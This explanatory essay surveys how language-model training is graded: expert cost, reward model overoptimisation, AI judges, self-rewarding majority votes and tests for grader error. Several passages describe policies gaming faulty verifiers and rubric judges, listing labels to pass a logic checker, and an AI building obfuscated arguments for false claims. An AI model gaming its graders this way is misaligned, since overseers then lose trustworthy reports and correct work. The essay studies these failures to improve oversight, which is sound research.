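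But Lean checks only the formal version. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If a developer used Lean's result as the reward here, a written argument that nobody had checked would get full marks as long as the formal proof was correct.

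A later claim shows how slow expert review can be. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, and let five physicists decide when to release it. They published it about a month later with written assessments. According to *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical post on a Columbia University mathematics site, the assessments of the central material are mainly comparisons of the Lean code with the prose, and those of two other parts are "highly incomplete". The post also argues that OpenAI exaggerated what the work achieved, which Lean cannot check.

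Experts sometimes grade hard work without pay. Three computer scientists agreed to examine OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast computers can solve certain problems that two of the three helped formulate. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that they are unpaid and do not regard their involvement as certifying the result. The work still takes time from their own research.

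Training would need far more checking than publication did, because OpenAI could choose which results to publish, while reinforcement learning needs grades for failed attempts too. Eight attempts at each of 4,000 problems would produce 32,000 proofs. If each proof took an expert a week to check, grading them all would take 640 years of expert work. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) also notes that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

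### Too few prompts and too few successes

A small number of grades can limit training even if every grade is correct. Suppose a developer can afford 2,000 perfect grades and samples a group of eight outputs for each problem, which covers 250 problems. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time, only about 19 groups contain a right answer and give the policy anything to learn from. If the problems cover 100 specialist topics, at least 81 of them contribute nothing.

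Rare mistakes are also easy to miss. If a dangerous error occurs in one output in 5,000, there is a 67% chance that none of the 2,000 graded outputs contains it. The developer then has no grade to use in training the policy to avoid the error, and may not know the error exists.

Choosing easier problems would produce more successes per grade, but would leave out the tasks on which the developer most wants the model to improve. Other ways to stretch a budget rely on cheaper graders, which bring back the errors described in earlier sections.

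### Grades that describe an older policy

Training also changes what the policy writes, so grades collected at the start become less relevant. Suppose 1% of the policy's proofs begin with a computer search. Of 2,000 graded proofs, about 20 use a search. If those 20 get high grades, training may shift the policy until half its proofs use one. Experts will then have judged the method used in half the policy's proofs only about 20 times, perhaps only on problems that suited it.

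New grades would show whether the method works elsewhere. But a developer who has spent the budget must either stop training or replace the experts, usually with a reward model.

### Late grades on long tasks

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes low throughput, where the budget can't buy enough grades, from high latency, where grades arrive too late. Paying more graders to work at once can raise throughput, but more money often can't shorten an experiment.

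The chemical test imagined at the start took three weeks. A run of 500 training steps, where each step needs the results of the last, would take almost 29 years even if a laboratory could test all 256 outputs of a step at the same time. At 17 hours per step, the time OpenAI needed to formalise and verify its Navier–Stokes solution, the same run would take nearly a year.

A developer could avoid the wait by continuing to train while the tests run. The results would then apply to outputs from several updates ago, which the policy might no longer produce. Shlegeris notes that online training, which grades the policy's current outputs as it learns, works worse when the labels come late.

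On long tasks, one grade also has to cover many decisions. If a proof has 100 steps and the policy gets each one right 95% of the time, only 0.6% of its proofs are entirely correct. A failed proof contains about 95 good steps and five bad ones, but a single grade at the end doesn't show which are which. GRPO gives every word in an output the same advantage, so when the policy does produce a correct proof, training makes the good steps in the failed ones less likely along with the bad. These errors average out over enough proofs, but a developer with few grades may never get that many. Grading each step would solve this but would take up to 100 judgments per proof.

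### What happens when a reward model fills the gaps?

A reward model trained on a few thousand human comparisons can grade millions of outputs. But it has to extrapolate to outputs unlike those it was trained on, and the policy can learn to produce the ones it overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true reward. In each pair of answers, they labelled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred, and they trained smaller reward models, or proxies, on these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

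All the labels were correct by the gold model's standard, so the harm came from what the proxies failed to learn because they had too few examples or were too small.

The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores update the policy itself. To measure how far either method had moved the policy, they used the KL divergence between its output probabilities and those of the initial policy. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold reward followed

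best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain over the initial policy. α describes how much the policy gains per unit of distance early on, and β describes how quickly the gains fade. Both depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data behind it.

Under both formulas, the gold reward rises and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its initial value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its initial value at about 2.7 times that distance. The table shows the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration.

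| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten, although the proxy scores the chosen answer higher. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted the results well up to n = 60,000.

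### Why the true reward falls

Random errors in a reward model would reduce the gain but not reverse it. Measure scores from their average, and suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed. The expected true reward of an answer is then

proxy score × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores two points above the mean on the proxy is, on average, one point better than the mean answer. A higher score still indicates a better answer on average.

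The fall therefore needs another explanation, and Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in nearly every comparison the proxy learned from, the proxy learns to reward length. That works for ordinary answers but not for the very long ones the policy eventually writes. Some comparisons of very long answers would correct the proxy, but the initial policy rarely writes such answers.

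### How much does more preference data help?

Gao and colleagues kept the proxy's size fixed at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More comparisons led to a higher gold reward and a smaller gap between it and the proxy's score. When they varied the proxy's size as well, proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same data four times instead of once didn't change the gold reward, but four times as much new data raised it substantially.

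A penalty on KL divergence did not raise the gold reward the policy could reach at a given KL divergence. The penalty acted much like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. It is also hard to know when to stop without trusted grades, because the proxy's score shows no peak.

A better use of extra grades may be to collect them as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh comparisons, would add

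βd log k

to the final gold reward. Four rounds would add 1.39βd, and sixteen would add 2.77βd. If each round needs the same number of comparisons, the bill quadruples from four rounds to sixteen but the improvement only doubles. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the researchers did not test it.

The experiment also could not show the effect of human mistakes, because the gold model's preferences were the truth by definition. In practice, a policy can exploit both the reward model's errors in predicting human graders' judgments and the graders' own errors. More comparisons from the same graders would reduce only the reward model's errors.

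### What later work changed

Some newer methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods can overoptimise too. It used GPT-4's judgments as the true reward, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

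Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat post-training as a choice among many answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons and K the allowed KL divergence, the expected gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

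where p is the chance that a response in the data is a possible answer to a new prompt. If K is the smaller term, the policy has not used all the information in the comparisons. If the other term is smaller, moving further from the initial policy cannot raise the limit. A developer should therefore increase K only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Under this formula, spending more on comparisons improves results very slowly. With p = 1, increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. With p = 0.01, the same increase raises the limit by 84%, from 2.3σ to 4.2σ. Extra comparisons therefore matter more when each one is relevant to fewer new prompts, as on specialised tasks.

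The researchers tested the predicted shape with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000. For the smallest proxies trained on clean labels, a curve proportional to the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, and the square root was clearly better only for the larger proxies trained on clean labels. The same shape still fitted, though slightly less closely, when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

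These runs started with far fewer than the 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed, so that threshold may not apply to newer models. However, Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the gold model, which a real developer wouldn't have. They also selected or reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already written, and they leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

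### Is reliable oversight only a matter of cost?

Shlegeris thinks the more central difficulty in overseeing capable AI systems is that an AI may take a great many actions, each of which a person could eventually assess, but only with an impractical amount of work. He argues that people often misunderstand the problem and imagine actions that no human could ever understand. On this view, the purpose of better oversight methods is to get more accurate grades for the same amount of human time.

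A developer has to decide how much to spend on checking each action. Suppose a project has $100 million for oversight and its AI agents submit a million software changes, which allows $100 per change. If finding a hidden vulnerability takes $10,000 of expert work, the project could afford that work on any particular change, but on only 1% of all changes. These audits would show how common such vulnerabilities are, but 99% of them would go undetected.

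Shlegeris accepts that some very subtle actions would be effectively impossible to assess because doing so would cost more than the whole project's budget. He doubts that this will be common for the first AI systems to transform society, which he expects to be only slightly smarter than people. He also suggests that larger models may learn more from each grade, in which case developers could buy far fewer grades and spend much more on each. One reader pointed to a study in which larger reinforcement learning models did learn from fewer examples, though the setting involved several agents.

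Much of the mathematics case supports his view. Someone found the sign error within a day, and formal proofs can replace much of the expert reading with computing time. But mathematics is unusual in having a mechanical test of validity.

On other tasks, a reliable grade may not be available at any price, because a larger panel of specialists does not remove an error that they all share. Shlegeris could reply that the money should go to an experiment instead. This works if a decisive experiment exists, but there may not be one for the judgments that concern Bowkis and colleagues, such as whether an AI system is safe to release. Money also cannot shorten a test whose result depends on what happens ten years from now.

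Long arguments are also hard to grade. A commenter who agreed with Shlegeris linked to work on obfuscated arguments, in which an AI argues for a false claim in so many plausible steps that nobody can find the faulty one. A person could assess each step at a reasonable cost and still approve the whole argument. Enough checking would in principle expose the error, so the problem is partly cost, but the number of steps to check may grow faster than any budget.

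Shlegeris calls for research into how the quality of human oversight changes as people spend more on it, for example when they audit code for deliberately hidden flaws. If errors keep falling as reviewers get more time, the obstacle is cost, but if errors level off above zero, the reviewers share a blind spot that extra time doesn't remove. Researchers can measure this only on tasks where they already know the answers, and careful checking may work best on those tasks.

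## Can cheap grades stand in for expensive ones?

A developer who can't afford expert grades for every output can have a cheaper grader handle most of the grading and use experts for only a small part. The cheaper grader may be a crowd worker, an AI judge or even the policy itself. The developer must then decide how many expert grades to buy and what to use them for.

### Many weak labels or a few good ones?

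In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice on binary text classification tasks. They assumed that a correct label cost $1 and a weak one $0.10. A model with 0.5 billion parameters produced the weak labels, standing in for a cheap annotator. They trained Llama-3 8B on weak labels and then on correct ones, and looked for the mix that gave the highest accuracy at each budget.

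| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Weak labels are the better purchase when the budget is too small to buy enough correct labels for the model to learn the task. Once the budget covers enough correct labels, weak ones are no longer worth their price. On budgets in between, the model first learns most of what it can from weak labels, and a smaller number of correct labels then improves it further. At $257, the best mix is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, which splits the money about evenly. At $1,025, only about 4% of the money is spent on weak labels.

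The best mix is less certain than it looks in the table, because accuracy varied by one to three points between runs. With a budget of $1,025, Mallen and Belrose also tried buying correct labels only for the examples where the model's confidence was lowest. This also reached 82% accuracy, but with 90% weak labels.

Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, 256 or 1,024 correct labels elicited most of what Llama-3 70B knew, but did not reliably do the same for Llama-3 8B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's training service accepted, so weak labels were never worth buying for that model. The researchers call this result weak evidence, since OpenAI's service or the model's earlier training may partly explain it.

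These models are now old, and all of them had probably learned much of the material already. Ten labels can be enough to show a model which task people want done, but a model that has to learn something new may need many more.

### Why a judge saves at most half the trusted labels

Developers also need grades to measure how good a model is. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if a cheap judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. This holds however many grades the judge provides, and it also applies to crowd workers who stand in for experts.

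The correction works by having experts check a sample. The judge grades a large number of outputs, and experts grade n others that the judge has also graded. The estimate is

judge's average on the large set + average of (expert's grade − judge's grade) on the sample

If the judge accepts 80% of outputs, and experts accept five percentage points fewer than the judge on the sample, the corrected estimate is 75%. It is right on average, but it still varies because the sample is small. If the judge's grades are unlimited and the developer gives them the best possible weight, the variance is

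(1 − ρ²) × Var(true grade) / n

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. The judge therefore saves a share ρ² of the trusted labels. If ρ² is 0.5, half as many labels give the same precision.

An example with two-choice questions shows why ρ² stays below 0.5. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. The judge answers the same questions, also gets 900 right, and marks the model wrong wherever their answers differ. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 of the model's mistakes. But the judge's own 100 mistakes must then fall on questions the model got right, so half of the 200 answers it marks wrong are actually correct.

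| Model's mistakes that the judge catches | False alarms | Trusted labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 100 | 100 | 44% |
| 90 of 100 | 90 | 39% |
| 40 of 100 | 40 | 15% |

The saving approaches 50% only if the model and the judge are both nearly perfect and make different mistakes. It shrinks quickly if they share mistakes, as in the last row. A much better judge, one that caught all 100 mistakes and raised only ten false alarms, would save about 90% of the labels. In tests on MMLU and a chatbot benchmark, Dorner and colleagues saw savings above 50% only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

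An uncorrected judge can also rank models in the wrong order, even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose a judge gets 800 two-choice questions right and the rest wrong, and every model gets those 800 right plus some of the others. Each additional right answer disagrees with the judge, so the best model gets the lowest score. Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this error when they used Llama-3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to rank ten leading models.

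Their limit applies to evaluation, where the goal is an accurate average score. Training needs a grade for each output, and correcting the average doesn't show which grades are wrong. But training doesn't need an accurate average, only grades that tend to favour the better outputs. If a judge with ρ² = 0.5 made only random errors, the earlier formula for noisy grades implies that training would need about twice as many outputs as with perfect grades. A developer could easily afford that with a cheap judge, but the judge's errors may not be random.

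### How accurate must an AI judge be?

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI judges that check answers against a reference. Gupta and Joshi report that training against judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than before, while training against judges with an accuracy of 92% or more improved it. At least in that set-up, a judge therefore starts to help somewhere between those two accuracies.

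Random errors alone can't explain the harm. If a judge correctly grades 81% of right outputs and 81% of wrong ones, Youden's J is 0.62, and the theory predicts slower improvement. Either the judges' errors followed patterns that the policy could exploit, or their accuracy fell on the outputs that the policy wrote during training. Testing accuracy on a fixed set of outputs can miss both problems.

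The kind of error a judge makes matters too. On MATH-500, one AI verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Rule-based checkers reject many right answers in unusual formats, so AI verifiers can still look better on a fixed test. According to Egashira and colleagues, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that AI verifiers were more accurate on fixed data but easier to exploit, which led to worse results after training. With one fine-tuned judge, the reward diverged from true performance at about step 450.

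This also helps explain why a much better verifier may hardly improve training. *xVerify* (2025) describes a family of models trained to check long answers. Even the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, beat every other method in the comparison except GPT-4o. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify as the reward instead of Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, improved the policy by only 0.8 points.

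Policies trained against Math-Verify learn to put the final answer in the box that the checker reads, so the rejections that xVerify would have prevented become rare anyway. A fixed test doesn't show this, because its answers come from models that weren't trained against the checker. If a checker rejects 10% of right answers at random and accepts no wrong ones, J is already 0.9, so a perfect replacement would mainly make learning slightly faster.

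A better verifier helps more when it corrects errors that the policy can't easily avoid. TinyV, a small AI verifier, rechecks only the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. It raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. The TinyV paper does not report how many wrong answers the verifier accepted, so the risk that a policy could exploit it is unclear.

Where there is no reference answer, judges often score outputs against a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared weak and strong judges on such tasks. Among the criteria that a weak judge newly credited on medical questions, the share that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. But when other AI judges compared the trained and untrained models' answers without the rubric, they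 preferred the untrained model's for 78.4% of prompts. A more expensive judge applies the rubric more accurately, but doesn't make up for criteria the rubric omits.

Accuracy is not a reliable way to choose between graders. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that works through a checklist and trained better policies than specialised reward models did, although it was less accurate than them on RewardBench, a standard test.

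### Why nine judges count as two

If one judge is unreliable, a developer could average several. Kohli tested this with nine AI judges and about 1,000 items in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the source of the earlier estimate that nine judges are worth about two independent votes. Kohli recorded which judges were wrong on each item and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

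k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With nine judges and r = 0.391, this gives 2.18. The measured correlation is slightly below the 0.44 inferred earlier, which raises the limit for an unlimited number of judges from about 2.3 to about 2.6.

All nine judges were right on 290 items and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. Many of the shared mistakes came from using the label "contradiction" too often. That label accounted for 51% of the confusions on the items that all nine got wrong, but was the correct label for only 16.5% of items overall.

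Requiring a unanimous verdict therefore helps less than it seems to. If the nine judges had to accept or reject outputs and their errors followed the same pattern, about 15% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong (51 out of 341).

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes have given mixed results. In Kohli's study, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Gupta and Joshi's method, which models the influences that judges share, beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Nobody has yet tested either approach in reinforcement learning.

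### What happens when the policy grades itself?

The cheapest grader is the policy being trained. Majority-vote training needs no answer key, because the policy answers a question many times and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common one.

At first, most of the rewards can be correct even when most of the majority answers are wrong. In an early study by Zuo and colleagues (2025), 37% of the majority answers were correct when training began, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose all 64 answers to a hard problem are wrong and the most common one appears five times. The vote wrongly rewards those five answers and correctly gives zero to the other 59, so 92% of the rewards are correct.

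That accuracy depends on the wrong answers being scattered. The average reward is the share of answers that match the most common one, so the policy can always raise it by giving that answer more often. If training raises the most common wrong answer from five copies to 50, the average reward rises from 8% to 78%, but only 14 of the 64 rewards are right. When the most common answer to a question is wrong, the policy's own answers act much like a wrong answer key.

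Short runs can still help a lot. Zuo and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2, although the model may have seen the problems before. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that in longer runs on large training sets, this and every other self-generated reward they studied eventually led to collapse, within roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% over about 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

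According to He and colleagues, these methods reinforce the answers the model already tends to give, so they help where its most common answer is right and do harm where it is wrong. The researchers propose using the number of training steps before collapse to measure how good the model's initial distribution over answers is, which would help a developer judge whether reinforcement learning is likely to work.

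Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether wrong majority answers cause the collapse by repeating the training without the questions on which the majority was wrong. Performance stayed stable. A developer couldn't do this in practice, because it requires knowing all the correct answers, but the result suggests that identifying the wrong majorities would prevent much of the damage.

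An outside check can improve training on majority-vote answers even if the check is imperfect. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards the majority answer only after a Lean proof confirms it. Across three models, it matched training with correct answers, scoring 35.40 against 35.56 in one comparison. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) used a much weaker check. Only 25–39% of the answers it accepted were right, yet using its verdicts to give some votes more weight beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons. Discarding every answer it rejected did harm, so a check this weak should inform the vote but not decide the outcome alone.

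### Using trusted grades to correct a judge

A developer can also use trusted grades to measure the cheap judge's mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) did this for AI agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. An AI judge decided from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed its task. The researchers wrote 7,560 tasks and set aside a third of them to estimate how often the judge wrongly accepted or rejected an attempt. They then adjusted the rewards with the backward correction described earlier.

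Training on the corrected rewards raised the success rate from 8.4% to 20.3% on macOS, from 33.1% to 44.2% on Windows and from 28.3% to 43.2% on Linux. On average, this was 5.1 points better than training on the judge's raw verdicts. But Egashira and colleagues describe this kind of correction as effectively a change in learning rate. A developer might therefore get some of the gain by tuning the learning rate instead, without any labels.

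A single pair of error rates is also too crude if some outputs are harder to judge than others. In *CleanRM*, Pan and colleagues estimate separate rates for each item. They note that noisy grades alone are generally not enough to estimate these rates, so they add a small set of trusted grades. They then choose error rates that make the corrected noisy grades resemble the trusted grades of similar items. They report better reward models and policies than with competing methods. The method assumes that items that look similar to a language model deserve similar grades. That assumption may fail on technical work, where one wrong sign can change the grade.

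Trusted grades can also show whether an apparent bias needs correcting. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for judges that favour long answers. It helped on LLMBar, a dataset where human graders did not share the judge's preference for length. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, humans gave longer summaries higher scores (correlation 0.79), and the correction made the judge worse at finding the best ones. On a third dataset, Nectar, the correction reduced the share of the two best answers that the judge found from 58% to 52%, although the reference ranking came from GPT-4, which may itself favour detail.

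### A perfect verifier every few steps

In arithmetic experiments with planted errors, Egashira and colleagues mixed cheap and trusted grades by using a faulty verifier for most training steps and a perfect one for the rest. When the error had caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier every tenth step was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. When the error had caused a collapse, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and they had to use the perfect verifier every second step to prevent it.

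In a run of 500 steps with 256 outputs each, using trusted grades on one step in ten takes 12,800 grades, and using them on every second step takes 64,000. At the illustrative price of $100 per expert grade, the first costs about $1.3 million and the second $6.4 million.

The policy usually kept the habit that fooled the faulty verifier, but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Once the policy had learned to exploit the faulty verifier, that verifier accepted everything, so nearly all the useful learning came from the steps with the perfect verifier. A developer who mixes trusted and faulty grades should check that the mixture works better than training on the trusted grades alone.

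### Which trusted labels are worth buying?

Wang and colleagues trained a policy on mathematics problems, using correct answers for 20% of them and majority-vote answers for the rest. Performance improved when they dropped the majority-vote answers and trained only on the 20%. This was true whether they chose the 20% at random or by another simple rule, such as how widely the policy's answers varied.

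They also found that some labels are worth much more than others. They measure a label's value by how much it would change the advantages in GRPO:

gap = √(Σ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²)

Here Aᵢ is output i's advantage when outputs are graded against the correct answer, and Ãᵢ is its advantage when they are graded against the majority answer. If the majority answer is correct, the gap between them is zero, and getting the correct label makes no difference to training.

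Suppose two of eight answers are right, and three others share the same wrong answer, so that answer wins the vote. The correct label gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73, while the majority label gives each right answer −0.77 and each of the three wrong ones +1.29. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of eight advantages is 4.8. If none of the eight answers is right, the correct label produces no update, and the distance is only 2.8.

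In the simplest case they analyse, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is 1 − gap²/(2G), where G is the number of answers. A cosine of 1 means the updates point the same way, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. In the first example the cosine is −0.45, so the vote pushes the policy partly in the wrong direction. The best problems to buy labels for are therefore those that the policy sometimes solves but where a wrong answer wins the vote.

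Nobody can calculate the gap before buying the label, so Wang and colleagues built a method called CARE to predict the gap. It uses two small classifiers, whose inputs are the policy's internal activity, the spread of its answers and their lengths. CARE keeps, at reduced weight, the majority answers that seem most reliable, buys correct answers where they seem most valuable, and skips the other problems. It updates the classifiers with each new label during training.

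The table gives average scores on six sets of math problems for three sizes of Qwen3. "Largest gap" means the researchers used the true gap to choose the labels, which a real developer couldn't do.

| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% correct, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
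| 20% correct, largest gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| 20% correct, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All correct | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling randomly chosen problems added almost nothing to majority voting and did not prevent collapse. Choosing problems by the true gap helped the two larger models but not the smallest. CARE recovered 71%, 55% and 88% of the difference between majority voting and full labelling. It could beat choosing by the true gap because it also skipped doubtful problems, while the true-gap method trained on every remaining majority answer, right or wrong. The reliable majority answers were still useful, since CARE's scores fell when the researchers removed them.

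On the smallest model, CARE matched full labelling with 40% of the labels. Such reductions in labelling may be hard to repeat on tasks without short answers. In mathematics, you can use one correct answer to grade every attempt at a problem, but each legal memo or research plan needs its own grade, so a group of eight would need eight trusted grades instead of one. Majority voting also doesn't work when every output is different.

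## How can the three failures be told apart in practice, and how does one lead to another?

The remedy for bad grades depends on what is wrong with them. More graders reduce random error, a different kind of grader may avoid a shared mistake, and more money helps when good grades exist but are scarce. Five tests can help a developer identify which problem a training run has.

| Test | Random error | Systematic error | Grades too expensive |
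|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the same output again with independent graders | Verdicts differ | Verdicts agree, if the graders share the mistake | No direct sign |
| Send a random sample to a better grader | Mistakes follow no pattern | Mistakes recur on similar outputs | The affordable sample is too small to tell |
| Add more grades of the same kind | The error keeps shrinking | The error levels off above zero | The error is still shrinking when the money runs out |
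| Plot given reward against trusted grades during training | Both rise together | Given reward rises while trusted grades stall or fall | The two diverge because a reward model has too few grades to learn from |
| Break errors down by difficulty and by feature of the output | Error rates are similar everywhere | Errors concentrate in certain categories | Some categories have hardly any trusted grades |

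Each test can mislead, and all but the first need some trusted grades.

### Regrading and auditing a sample

Regrading is the easiest test to run, but it misses shared mistakes and does not show why graders disagree.

A better grader can expose a shared mistake, but it can also be wrong. *AutoVerifier* (2026) examined 80 cases where an automated verifier disagreed with a benchmark's label, and sorted them into verifier mistakes, ambiguous reference answers, questions with several valid answers, and probable faults in the label. In the leaky-test experiment, only about 48% of the apparent false acceptances were actually wrong, and Zhang found shares of 45% and 63% with two other model families. A developer who trusted the larger test set completely would have greatly overcounted the wrong programs.

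The direction of the mistakes can also mislead, because even random errors can be mostly false acceptances or mostly false rejections. If 99% of outputs are wrong and a verifier randomly misjudges 10% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones, it makes 99 false acceptances for every false rejection. To identify systematic error, the developer has to look at right and wrong outputs separately and check whether the mistakes within each group have something in common.

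A small audit can miss a serious error rate. Suppose an expert checks 100 wrong outputs and the verifier rejected them all. A verifier with a 3% false positive rate would pass this audit about 5% of the time. If the policy succeeds on 1% of its attempts, about three-quarters of the outputs that verifier rewards would be wrong. Because training reinforces the rewarded outputs, it makes sense to also audit a random sample of them.

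The sample should also cover many questions. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) studied 24,998 groups of answers by a small Qwen model, each containing eight answers to the same mathematics problem. Verifier errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. By the earlier formula for correlated judges, an audit of 800 answers, eight for each of 100 problems, would give about as much information on the error rate as 170 answers to 170 different problems.

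Xin warns that differences in difficulty can produce such clustering even when errors are independent within each problem. Suppose a verifier rejects every wrong answer and, at random, 20% of right ones. It misgrades a fifth of the answers to easy problems, where every answer is right, and none of the answers to very hard problems, where every answer is wrong. If the two kinds of problem are equally common, the errors have a correlation of 0.11 within groups.

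### Looking for patterns in the errors

Xin also had people check 5,556 of the answers, with extra weight on cases where verifiers disagreed. A verifier that required an exact text match was right on 94% of answers with stray spaces at the end, but on only 60% of answers with units. A verifier that compared numbers was right on all the answers with units that it could read, but on only 75% of those that ended in a full stop. These differences, which an average error rate would hide, show where each verifier fails and where a second one would help.

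Testing many features will turn up some patterns by chance. If a developer tests 40 features at the usual 5% significance level, about two will look important even when all errors are random, so the developer needs to confirm any pattern on a new sample. Features can also be correlated. Hard problems tend to need long answers, so a verifier that makes more errors on hard problems can seem biased against long answers.

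### Watching how the error behaves

Averaging more grades reduces random error but not shared error, so measuring the error at two panel sizes is enough to estimate both. In the example at the start, the mean squared error was 5 with one grade per output and 2 with four. Going from one grade to four removes three-quarters of the random part. The error fell by 3, so the random part must be 3 / 0.75 = 4, and the remaining 1 is shared.

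However, the developer measures these errors against trusted grades, so any mistakes in the trusted grades end up in the remainder. If the trusted grades have random errors with a variance of 0.5, the two figures become 5.5 and 2.5. The shared part then appears to be 1.5, and the developer attributes the trusted grader's errors to the ordinary graders.

Plotting the training reward and the true reward during training shows whether the policy is exploiting an error. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which policies had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether they labelled the examples correctly. The policies learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule, and the two rewards diverged at about step 250.

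The gap between the given reward and the true success rate can change without exploitation. With random errors of 10% in each direction, the given reward rises from 18% to 58% as true success rises from 10% to 60%, so it starts above the true rate and ends below it. A rise in the given reward is more worrying when the true rate does not rise.

If a reward model supplies the grades, the policy may be exploiting either the human graders' shared bias or the reward model's own errors. To find out which, the developer can ask the ordinary graders to judge some of the policy's current outputs that the trusted grader rejects. If the ordinary graders approve of these outputs, the policy is exploiting their shared bias. If they also reject the outputs, the reward model has misjudged unfamiliar outputs, and more ordinary grades should help.

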